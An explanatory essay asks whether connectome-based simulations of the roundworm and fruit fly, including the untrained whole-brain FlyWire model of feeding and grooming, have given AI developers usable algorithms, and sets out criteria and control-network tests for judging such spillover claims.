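# Simulated Fly and Worm Nervous Systems: Have They Given AI Anything It Can Use?

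## Fly and worm wiring diagrams and the worry about spillover

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses through which they signal. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, and in the 2020s they finished several for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers have built computer models from these maps, and some predict how the living animal's neurons respond and what the animal then does. The models are early steps in brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce the workings of a particular brain in software. Some writers on AI risk suspect that developers will extract useful algorithms from unfinished emulations long before anyone can emulate a whole human brain. This is disputed, and the worm and the fly are the first animals on which anyone can check it.

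### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its branches collect input from other neurons, and many kinds of neuron fire a brief pulse, called a spike, when the combined input pushes their voltage past a threshold. Most contacts in a connectome are chemical synapses. The sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a gap about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, and receptor molecules on the receiving neuron respond to it. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, and an inhibitory one makes it less active. Modellers call the direction of this effect the sign of the connection, and its size the strength or weight.

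Neurons also signal through electrical synapses, or gap junctions, where current passes straight from one cell into the next. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptides (short protein fragments), change how neurons respond and can reach cells well away from where they are released. Activity also causes lasting changes in synapses or neurons. This is called plasticity, and it is the basis of learning.

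### How a connectome is made

Synapses are so small that mapping them in full has so far required electron microscopy of dead tissue. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure. They cut the nervous system of one adult female fly into 7,010 sections, imaged each one, and used software to stack the images into a three-dimensional volume. Artificial neural networks then traced every cell through the stack and marked the synapses. Such software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two, and 155 proofreaders spent about 38.6 person-years correcting these mistakes. AI has plainly helped connectomics, but whether connectomics has helped AI is still an open question.

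The end product is a graph showing which neurons contact which, at how many synapses, and where on the cell. It usually comes with a guess at each neuron's transmitter, which another neural network makes from the look of the synapses. For the FlyWire map of the fly brain, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each neuron releases a single main transmitter, that acetylcholine excites, and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. It acknowledges that some fly neurons release more than one transmitter. Whether a connection in a fly model excites or inhibits is therefore inferred from a predicted transmitter, and the result is good on average but sometimes wrong for a given cell.

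Even the wiring is incomplete. Software found about 130 million synapses in the FlyWire brain, but only 44.7% of the receiving ends could be attached to a proofread neuron, because the finest branches tend to get disconnected in the reconstruction. The share of connections missed is smaller, since two connected neurons usually share several synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect to have caught nearly all connections with more than nine synapses. The map is unreliable for weak connections, and their analyses ignore any with fewer than five.

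### The worm and fly maps

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite, the sex that biologists usually study, has 302 neurons, each of which has a name and can be identified from one worm to the next. Twenty of them belong to the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and three have no synapses. The reconstruction used in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* has 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. Including gap junctions is an advantage over the fly maps, which contain only chemical synapses. Biologists assembled the original worm map from several animals and have since extended it, most recently to both sexes and to the muscles.

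The adult fly's brain is much larger. FlyWire maps the brain of one seven-day-old female, with 139,255 neurons connected by 54.5 million synapses and sorted into more than 8,400 cell types. Over half of the neurons lie entirely within the visual system. Some modelling papers give smaller totals, around 127,000 or 128,000 neurons, which come from an earlier release of the same brain map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that this release had 127,978 neurons and that most of the missing ones were light-sensing cells of the eye.

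FlyWire stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which controls the fly's legs and wings and corresponds roughly to our spinal cord. A model built on FlyWire alone can activate the neurons that descend towards the cord but lacks the wiring they connect to there. Two maps first released in 2025 include both the brain and the cord. The one by Bates and colleagues has about 160,000 neurons from a female, including the roughly 1,300 that run down through the neck and 1,800 that run up. The other comes from a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image it, and proofreading took another 44 person-years. *Cell* published the finished version in September 2026. It has 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly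 central nervous system* (2026). Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, say it has 125 million connections and is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons.

The two maps are not equally complete. In the male map, 40.1% of detected synaptic connections have a proofread neuron on both sides. In the female brain-and-cord map, only 18% of synapses have an identified cell on both sides. If models built on different maps behave differently, the difference may therefore come from the reconstructions rather than the flies.

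One fly's wiring seems to represent flies in general reasonably well for strong connections. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that connections with more than ten synapses, or that supply over 1% of a cell's input, recur reliably from fly to fly. Exact synapse counts varied a good deal, even between the two halves of one brain. A model that works only with one fly's exact counts is therefore suspect.

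### What the wiring leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram would lack most of what a modeller needs to run it. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that anatomy often leaves the strength, sign and timing of a connection unclear, and that it does not show plasticity, neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses at all.

Receptors show why this matters. In the worm, a neuron called SAAD releases acetylcholine, which is usually excitatory, onto a sensory neuron called OLL. But OLL carries a receptor that lets in chloride when acetylcholine binds, and Randi and colleagues found that stimulating SAAD reduced OLL's activity. This effect can't be seen in an electron micrograph, so predicting it required gene-expression data, and confirming it required an experiment in a living worm.

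The strength of a connection is no easier to determine. Most simulations estimate it from the number of synapses, which is a sensible first guess. But Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that one inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. They also note that some large fly neurons work as several semi-independent compartments, so treating the whole cell as one unit may be a mistake.

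Worm neurons also communicate through neuropeptides. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) worked out which neurons make each peptide and which carry a receptor for it, then drew a link wherever the two were close enough for the signal to plausibly arrive. Under their conservative assumption about distance, 34% of all possible links between neurons were present, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs joined by a peptide link also shared a chemical synapse. These are potential links, inferred from genes and test-tube binding, and many may do little at any given moment. Still, the peptide network is more than ten times as dense as the wired one, so a model without it leaves out a lot.

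The most direct test of how much the gaps matter also comes from Randi and colleagues. In 113 immobilised worms, they activated single neurons with a laser and recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the others, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, with weights from synapse counts, signs from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger real one. Across all pairs, though, the predictions were worse than assigning every pair the same average response, scoring below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Fitting the weights and signs to the measurements, while keeping the known wiring, improved the agreement somewhat but left it poor. So did using mutant worms with a defect in the release of peptides and similar signals, which suggests that signalling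 outside the synapses explains only part of the mismatch.

I would not conclude from this that wiring is uninformative.

Worm neurons are a difficult case because they have many mixed signals and rely heavily on peptides, and the recordings came from animals that could not move. But the result still shows how much a modeller has to supply. Each missing quantity becomes a free parameter, an unmeasured number that someone must choose or fit. When a model succeeds, it is partly because of the map and partly because of those choices.

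A wiring diagram also doesn't explain how a nervous system works. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* that the functions of many worm neurons are still unknown, nearly four decades after the first map. For AI, this may be the more important gap. An engineer can do little with a list of contacts between worm cells, but could use a computational principle, a rule of information processing that someone can state and apply without the animal.

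### Simulation and emulation

People use the word "simulation" loosely. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reserves it for programs that match outward behaviour without the inner architecture, and on that basis counts large language models as simulations of brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is so different from a brain's. It is simpler to use "simulation" for any program that imitates a system, and to ask why each one behaves as it does.

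NeuroMechFly, a detailed virtual fly body, is a simulation in this broad sense. In the version Schons describes, it walks and grooms under biologically inspired control methods designed by engineers, and the fly's own neurons play no part. In a connectome-constrained model, a measured connectome fixes or limits the connections of a simulated network, and the modeller assumes or fits the rest. One example is the worm simulation that Randi and colleagues compared with their recordings.

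A partial emulation reproduces some parts or functions of a nervous system but not the whole. The best-known candidate is the fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, which follows signals from sugar-sensing neurons through the FlyWire wiring to the neurons that drive feeding. It does not reproduce learning, courtship or flight. It is also a connectome-constrained model. A model can be both, since "connectome-constrained" describes how people built it and "partial emulation" describes what it reproduces. The worm simulation is connectome-constrained, but the evidence above gives only weak support for calling it a partial emulation.

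An emulation, in the strict sense, is a simulation whose parts correspond to the parts of a particular brain and perform the same functions, so that its behaviour arises for the same reasons. Nobody has built one yet, even for the worm. An emulated fly would have to find food, learn which smells to avoid and court a mate because its simulated neurons did what the real ones do. Schons's requirements include a verified wiring diagram, varied cell types, connections that grow and shrink, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond timing and a virtual body. Some of that detail may prove unnecessary, but nobody knows how much, which is one reason to start with an animal whose nervous system is small enough to check.

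### The worry, and why small animals come first

The worry is that brain emulation research, though meant to produce a digital person, could end up speeding the arrival of powerful AI that has nothing human about it. Before researchers can emulate a whole human brain, they will come to understand pieces of it, such as how a type of neuron adjusts its connections or how a circuit stores a memory, and they will build tools for copying those pieces. If those pieces work well, AI developers will be well placed to use them without the rest of the brain. Below, "spillover" means knowledge gained in brain emulation research that makes AI systems more capable.

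The argument is mainly about human brains, but it can't yet be tested on them. Januszewski and Jain say that mapping their 86 billion neurons is not yet possible, and as of late 2025 the largest sample anyone had imaged from a rodent was about one cubic millimetre. For the worm and the fly, researchers have complete maps and whole-brain models, and a modern laptop can run an insect-sized model. Experimenters can also switch individual neurons on or off in the living animal and check whether a model predicted the result, which gives them some way to tell a real partial emulation from a program that only looks like one.

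AI developers have also had access to the wiring diagrams. The worm's was published forty years ago, and the fly's are free to download. If a connectome and a rough model were enough to yield valuable algorithms, developers have had time to find them, at least with the worm. The complete fly maps are only a few years old, so the lack of reported algorithms from them is weaker evidence that this approach doesn't work.

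Much of the worry about spillover, including the most serious part, concerns how brains learn. A connectome doesn't show this because it is a snapshot of a single dead animal. It includes the circuits that store a fly's memories of smells, but researchers need experiments on living flies to find the rules by which the synapses in those circuits change.

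## How to judge a claim that brain emulation has helped AI

Claims that brain emulation has helped AI range from the strong (an engineer copied a learning rule out of a fly) to the very weak (an engineer once read about flies and felt encouraged). Only the strong ones bear much on the worry about spillover. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Can someone state the finding without mentioning the animal?
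2. Did it come from the connectome or a simulation of it, or from older anatomy, physiology or engineering?
3. Does it beat a matched control on a task AI developers care about? (A matched control is a comparison network equal in size, sparsity and training, but without the animal's specific wiring.)
4. Would AI have had it anyway?
5. Has anyone adopted it in a working system?

An idea with good answers to all five questions would be a clear case of spillover. Most ideas will have mixed answers, and it matters which ones are bad. An idea that fails only question 5 could still be dangerous, since someone may adopt it later, whereas engineers have nothing to use from an idea that fails question 1.

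### Principles, findings, tools and inspiration

Question 1 is whether there is a computational principle, such as "apply the same small filter at every position in an image." That is the central idea of convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision, and a programmer can follow it without knowing anything about eyes. "Acetylcholine quiets the worm neuron OLL" is a biological finding. It is true and was hard to establish, but a programmer can't use it. Findings sometimes contain principles, but someone has to extract them before AI can benefit.

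Restating an algorithm in ordinary mathematical language can show that it isn't new. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, did this for six optimisation methods, which are procedures that search for the best solution to a problem. The antlion method turned out to be a variant of evolution strategies, a family of methods decades older, and the other five were variants of a method from 1995. None contained a new idea. The grey wolf method had 8,468 citations by then, so citation counts are a poor guide to whether a method is new.

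Connectomics has also contributed software to AI. Google's connectomics team wrote TensorStore, a library for storing enormous arrays of numbers, to help it handle brain images. Jain (2024), in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, reports that machine learning developers now use it widely. Google's *TensorStore for High-Performance, Scalable Array Storage* describes its use in training the language model PaLM, where engineers had to save the model's parameters repeatedly without slowing the training. This is real help to AI, and it easily passes question 5. But it isn't evidence that emulations reveal algorithms that AI can use, because the library contains nothing about how brains compute, and anyone training models of that size would have needed something like it.

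Inspiration is harder to identify, because almost any resemblance between a program and a brain can pass for it. Two famous cases in the history of AI show how much the word "inspiration" can obscure.

### Where the idea came from, and whether AI needed it

Convolutional networks are a standard example of neuroscience helping AI, but they do less well on question 2 than their reputation suggests. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima based a forerunner of these networks on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to the recordings and found that they contradict a key assumption. A convolutional layer uses identical copies of one filter across the whole image, but Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed from one another in layout and size, and the patches of the visual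 field they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Engineers took a rough plan from the recordings and added the identical copies themselves. Those copies are much of what made the method practical, because they leave the network with far fewer numbers to learn.

Gershman's other case is temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its forecast of future reward using its own next forecast. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who helped to develop the method, were also trying to explain how animals learn. They published accounts of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the later account used the method. Between the two, researchers had worked out the engineering problem. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of the idea, the method should have appeared in the 1981 account.

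Hassabis and colleagues (2017) are more hopeful in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They call neuroscience a rich source of inspiration for new algorithms, and would treat any newly found brain computation that is critical to a mental ability as an excellent candidate for AI. The main question is whether researchers can find an algorithm by studying a brain without already having something like it in mind. Gershman thinks they can't, because they wouldn't know which details to keep. Two historical cases don't settle this, and neither involved a connectome, but they are a good reason to check the history when someone says that an algorithm came from a fly.

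An algorithm's date helps show whether it could have come from brain emulation. One that predates the complete fly maps can't have been based on them, however fly-like it looks, and may instead be based on decades of microscopy and electrode recordings. It would still be evidence that studying brains can help AI, but not that emulating them does.

Question 4, whether AI researchers would have found the idea anyway, is harder because nobody can rerun history. The best clue is whether engineers reached the same idea independently. Sometimes they have it first and biologists then find it in an animal, which Gershman calls convergence and regards as a hint that the algorithm is on the right track. This helps developers who can't tell which of their existing ideas is best, but much less than a new algorithm would. The answer can also be a length of time, because the worry is partly about speed.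 An idea that AI researchers would have found two years later counts as two years of spillover.

### What each control rules out

Experiments can answer much of question 3. When a network with an animal's wiring does well at a task, the wiring may not have contributed, since many kinds of trained networks do well. The network therefore needs to be compared with control networks, each of which keeps some features of the animal's network and scrambles or drops the rest.

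| Control | What it shares with the animal's network | What the animal's network rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | Every connection, and the same set of strengths, dealt out at random | That any arrangement of those strengths on this wiring would do |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections | That these numbers alone explain the result |
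| Random network of equal sparsity | The number of neurons and the number of connections | That sparsity alone explains the result |
| Ordinary trained network | The number of trainable parameters | That any network with this many parameters would do |

Shuffling the weights is informative only if they came from the connectome, for instance as synapse counts. If the modellers trained every weight from a random start, none of them came from the animal.

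The rewired control preserves each neuron's degree, the number of connections it sends and receives, but changes which neurons it connects to. To make one, a program picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with A to D and C to B. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset explain in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* that such networks show how much of a network's structure its degrees alone account for.

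The program that rewires the control network has to make a lot of swaps. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) made 250,000 swaps in a fly network with about 1.5 million connections. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two-thirds of the control's wiring was still the fly's. It is therefore not very surprising that the two networks performed alike. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) made five swaps per connection, which left under 0.6% of the original wiring in place, and its fly network outperformed the rewired versions.

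Even if a network clearly outperforms a rewired version of itself, the comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible. In the network that Cho and colleagues used, about 30% of connections were matched by one running the other way between the same two neurons. Rewiring cut this to about 0.5%, and it also lengthened or shortened many routes through the network. If two-way connections were the cause, an engineer could add them to a random network without using the fly's wiring, and the finding would pass question 1. Testing this requires another control that keeps the two-way connections and scrambles everything else.

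AI developers care most about the comparison with an ordinary network, but a win over one is the weakest evidence about the animal's wiring. In a fully connected network, the number of connections is the square of the number of neurons, so a fixed number of parameters allows few neurons. To match the 25.6 million connections among 166,700 fly neurons, Cho and colleagues gave their ordinary network just 5,058 neurons. The two networks therefore differed in size and sparsity as well as wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) gets around this by comparing its fly-wired controller with rewired and random networks as well as an ordinary one.

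The comparison also shouldn't favour any network through its starting parameters or tuning. Dhiman found that fly wiring seemed to learn faster than a random network when both started with parameters already trained on the fly's wiring, but this advantage vanished when both started from the same random values. INFORMS's *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* reports similar problems with nature-inspired optimisation methods, whose inventors often compared them only with one another and sometimes tuned the rival methods less carefully.

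Finally, comparing the fly's wiring with one rewired network is not enough, because some rewired networks happen to perform better than others. Cho and colleagues used 20 in their largest comparison. The best possible result, the fly's wiring ranking first of 21, would happen by luck about one time in 21 if its wiring were no better than the rest.

Many researchers skip these steps. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, an experiment in which a network wired like a worm's nervous system helped make a simulated fly body walk, wrote that such controls are missing from much, if not most, of the work that models behaviour from nervous systems. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* estimates that more than three thousand studies in a decade made the related mistake of not testing new claims against what researchers already knew.

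### An invented example

Suppose a team builds a network with the wiring of a worm. (The numbers here are invented.) It has 300 neurons and 3,600 connections, which is 4% of the 90,000 possible. The team trains the connection strengths on a set of spoken commands, and the network recognises 91% of new ones. A fully connected network with the same number of connections has only 60 neurons, and it scores 84% after the same training. The team announces in a press release that a worm's brain beats standard AI by seven points.

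The team then makes 20 rewired versions and trains each the same way. They average 91%, ranging from 90% to 92%, and the worm's network ranks ninth of the 21, so which worm neurons connect to which has made no difference. Next, the team tries 20 random networks with 300 neurons and 3,600 connections. These also average 91%, so the number of connections each worm neuron has doesn't matter either.

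The remaining explanation for the gain is sparsity. The network spread 3,600 connections over 300 neurons instead of packing them into 60, and random wiring could have produced the same gain. Sparsity is a good principle, but AI researchers have studied sparse networks for years, so the idea can't be credited to the worm.

Slightly different scores would change the conclusion. If the random networks had averaged 87% and the rewired ones 91%, some of the improvement would come from how the worm distributes its connections, with a few neurons having many and most having few. The benefit would then be partly due to the worm, and an engineer could copy that distribution without the rest of the map. If the worm had scored 91% and every rewired version under 88%, the worm's particular wiring would explain the difference, and the team would have good reason to look for the feature responsible.

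### Tasks that developers care about

Even if a network beats every control, the result is of little use to AI if the task is a toy. It is also hard to predict from a small network how a large one would behave. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing power various innovations save when training language models. Most of those they tested saved less than a factor of two each. They estimate that two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both matter more at larger scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

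A method that saves a fifth of the computing in a network of 300 neurons may save none in a frontier model. A small test could also miss something valuable, because an advantage that is slight in a tiny network might grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution: because developers were scaling up, they may have found algorithms that work best at large scale. If so, they could have passed over some ideas that suit small networks. A good result on a toy task is a reason to run a bigger test, which a claim about frontier AI needs.

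### Adoption, and ideas that leave no trace

Adoption means that a developer uses the idea in a system that does a job, ideally one that gets worse without it. Citations are weaker evidence of adoption. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty asked inventors about earlier patents cited in their own, and included uncited patents for comparison. The inventors knew the cited patents much better, but about half of the citations matched no apparent flow of knowledge and only about a quarter matched a fairly clear one, partly because lawyers and patent examiners add citations that the inventor has never seen. Similar caution is warranted when a machine learning paper cites a connectome in its first paragraph.

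Some readers will find these standards too strict, since ideas often spread without leaving a traceable record. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives good grounds for this objection. The dangerous products it lists include methods, tools and the knowledge that something can be done. These can spread when researchers change jobs, or when outsiders hear that something works and invent their own version. An engineer who hears that a fly circuit learns from a single example might look for a way to do the same and cite nobody.

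Influence can go unrecorded, so a bad answer to question 2 or 5 should lower confidence in a claim without refuting it. But the possibility of unrecorded influence isn't evidence that it happened. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail", so theorists can assume anything they like about them. In response, *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1992) found a partial trail. It compared where a patent's citations came from with where similar research was already going on, and found that citations were more local than this would predict. A similar study of connectomics could check whether AI groups that hire its researchers go on to use more brain-derived methods than similar groups that don't. Companies do keep secrets, at least for a time, but large effects are hard to hide for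 long. If a fly circuit had given a company a major advance, former employees would know about it, and someone would probably have boasted about it in a talk.

The essay's author also suspects that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far because neuroscience has not got very far. If that is right, repeated negative answers for the fly and the worm would show that early emulation work has passed little to AI, but not whether more advanced work would be dangerous.

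## The untrained whole-brain fly model built from FlyWire

The whole-brain fly model is a surprisingly simple program. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) gave the same few electrical properties to all 127,400 proofread neurons in an early release of the FlyWire map, connected them according to the map, and did no training. They then made the sugar-tasting neurons fire and looked at which others responded. Most of the feeding and grooming predictions they could check held up in living flies.

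Shiu and colleagues could count synapses, but earlier modellers had much less data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, built a network of 20,089 neurons from light-microscope images of cells in many different flies. They aligned the images and had to guess which neurons were connected from how close their branches came. In a circuit with known wiring, this method found 71% of the true connections.

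### The equations

Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe its state: its voltage *v*, and *g*, the drive it is currently getting through its synapses, both in millivolts. Between spikes they change as follows:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*rest)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

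Here *v*rest is the resting voltage, −52 mV. The first equation pulls the voltage towards rest plus whatever drive is arriving, and the second makes the drive fade. When *v* reaches −45 mV the neuron fires, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. After a delay of 1.8 ms, the spike changes the drive *g* of each neuron it reaches by

*w* = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV.

The sign of a neuron's connections depends on its predicted transmitter. If more than half of its output sites are predicted to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the neuron as inhibitory. It treats all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin, which Shiu and colleagues acknowledge it represents less well.

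They took almost all of these numbers from earlier work on flies. The exception is the strength of a single synapse, 0.275 mV, which they chose so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz would drive MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, to about 80% of its maximum rate. They call it the model's one free parameter, and compare it with the 734 in a trained model of fly vision. They fitted only this number, but they also had to make other assumptions. For example, they gave all 127,400 cells the same threshold, although nobody has measured the threshold of each one.

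### How many synapses it takes to fire a neuron

Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through one excitatory synapse. Its drive jumps to 0.275 mV and starts to fade while the voltage slowly rises to meet it. Solving the two equations gives the voltage above rest, *t* milliseconds after the spike arrives:

0.275 × ⅓ × (e^(−*t*/20) − e^(−*t*/5)) mV

The voltage rise from one excitatory synapse peaks at 0.043 mV after about 9 ms. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so about 162 excitatory synapses (7 ÷ 0.0433) have to act at the same moment to fire the neuron. The number is large because the membrane responds four times more slowly than the synaptic input fades, so most of the input is gone before the voltage peaks.

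Fewer synapses are enough when the sending neurons fire repeatedly. A synapse whose sender fires at 100 Hz supplies an average drive of 0.275 × 100 × 0.005, or about 0.14 mV, so around 51 of them would hold a neuron at its threshold. Walker, Peña-Garcia and Devineni (2025) found a similar pattern in *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* when they ran the model on four kinds of taste neuron. Among the neurons directly downstream, those that fired typically had a median of more than 40 synapses from the taste cells, and those that stayed silent had fewer than ten.

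The map is least reliable for connections as small as four synapses. Each of these adds at most 0.17 mV per spike, so a single error has little effect. But the brain has a great many such connections, and together they can change the outcome.

### Feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the feeding organ under its head. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the rostrum, so an experimenter can check a prediction about MN9 by watching the fly. The whole path from taste neuron to motor neuron also lies inside the brain, so the FlyWire map includes it.

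In the simulation, sugar neurons firing at 10 Hz activated 45 neurons, and at 200 Hz they activated 455. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar neurons on only one side, the MN9 on the opposite side fired faster, consistent with how real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

Because the researchers had tuned the model to make MN9 fire in response to sugar, that result alone proves little. They therefore shuffled the connection weights. With sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in 100% of runs with the true weights and in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

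This is good evidence that the arrangement of weights matters, though it is weaker than it looks because the shuffled networks had to use a synaptic strength chosen to suit the real one. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) proves that if two wirings are equally good on average, keeping only the parameter settings at which one scores well will tend to put that one ahead. In Liu's model of the fly's memory centre, one part of the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 in accuracy when both used parameters tuned on the real wiring, but lost by 0.09 when Liu tuned each separately within limits set by recordings from flies.

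Liu did not retest the taste circuit, and a gap of 100 to 1 is probably too large to come from tuning alone. But the average connection in the model has only three or four synapses, so shuffling will usually replace a strong link in the path to MN9 with a weak one. The test therefore can't show whether MN9's response depends on this exact pattern of weights or only on some strong path from the sugar-sensing neurons.

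Predictions that were not used in tuning the model are better evidence. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and cause the proboscis to extend. In the model, all ten responded and eight activated MN9. The model was less accurate about which cells the response depends on. Of five that flies need, only three reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced in the model.

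The most impressive result concerned taste neurons named after a receptor they carry, Ir94e. Researchers had thought that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9. Shiu and colleagues then activated the Ir94e neurons in living flies using optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light, and the flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar less often. The model also correctly predicted that strong bitter input would stop the response to strong sugar and that Ir94e input wouldn't.

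The model's predictions about water mostly held. The team tested six cell types whose silencing was predicted to make flies respond less to water, and silencing five of them did. Silencing five other types was predicted to make no difference, and for four of them it made none. In the simulation, sugar activated 377 neurons and water at matched strength activated 391, with 250 in common. This overlap suggested that sugar neurons help flies to drink, and silencing them did make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water.

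### Grooming

The grooming tests are more independent because Shiu and colleagues had set the synaptic strength using feeding. When touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antenna are active, the fly cleans the antenna, through a small circuit that biologists had already worked out. The team activated 147 of these neurons in the model and searched for cells that could drive aDN1, one of the neurons that carry the command to groom. They found only four candidates besides aDN1 itself. Two were known members of the circuit, and the other two had very weak effects.

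The simulation also predicted one neuron's response better than synapse counts alone. Two groups of antennal neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. From these counts, one would expect both groups to excite aBN1, but only JO-CE did so strongly, both in the model and in recordings from flies. This is probably because JO-F neurons also excite three inhibitory cells that quiet aBN1. Silencing those three cells in the model let JO-F activate aBN1, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

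### What the accuracy figures mean

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 testable predictions were correct. Most of the 164 come from one experiment, in which they activated 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region, one at a time, and checked whether the rostrum moved. With the simulated cells firing at 50 Hz, the results were:

| | Rostrum extended | Rostrum did not extend |
|---|---|---|
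| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But only 14 of them moved the rostrum, so always answering "no" would have been right for 92, or 87%, which makes accuracy a poor measure here. The model's positive predictions are more informative. It found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, while 11 cell types picked at random would include only one or two of the 14 on average. Driving the simulated cells at 200 Hz instead added five false alarms, so the choice of firing rate matters somewhat.

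Without this screen, the accuracy is 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. This figure is the better guide to how the model does on harder questions, although many of the 58 predictions concern the same few circuits and are not independent. The team also chose feeding and grooming because biologists already understood them well. The model appears very good at tracing short paths from sensation to action, but the figures can't show how it would do on a randomly chosen part of the brain.

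The exact synapse strengths did not matter much. When Shiu and colleagues raised the strength of every synapse by 30%, accuracy fell to 88%, and when they lowered it by 30%, accuracy fell to 85%. They adjusted the sensory input to compensate, which made the test easier. Making inhibition 50% stronger or weaker lowered accuracy by only two or three points. Whether a synapse was excitatory or inhibitory mattered more. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

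*Connectomes*, a review of the field, argues that models this simple can predict only the activity of populations of neurons, not of single cells. That seems right for firing rates, and Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's absolute rates. But that limit is too strict for predictions of which cells matter, because many fly cell types consist of one or a few neurons and the model often identified the right ones.

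### Where the model fails

Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless its target is already firing. In a real brain, many neurons are always active, and releasing one from inhibition can make it fire. For example, activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which connects to a neuron just upstream of MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing Scapula, but Scapula is already silent in the model.

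Usnea, another cell type, strongly affects feeding in flies but has almost no effect in the model, which leaves out neuropeptides. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, so in those cells alone they disabled a gene that flies need to process them. These flies behaved like flies with Usnea silenced.

The model also leaves out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and all internal state, so the simulated fly is never hungry or full. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn. It also doesn't explain the order in which a dusty fly cleans its head, and synapse counts don't explain it either. Flies clean their eyes first, but *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 405 neurons serving the eye bristles have 9% of the synapses of all the head's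 bristle neurons, while 35 neurons serving the taste bristles have 45%.

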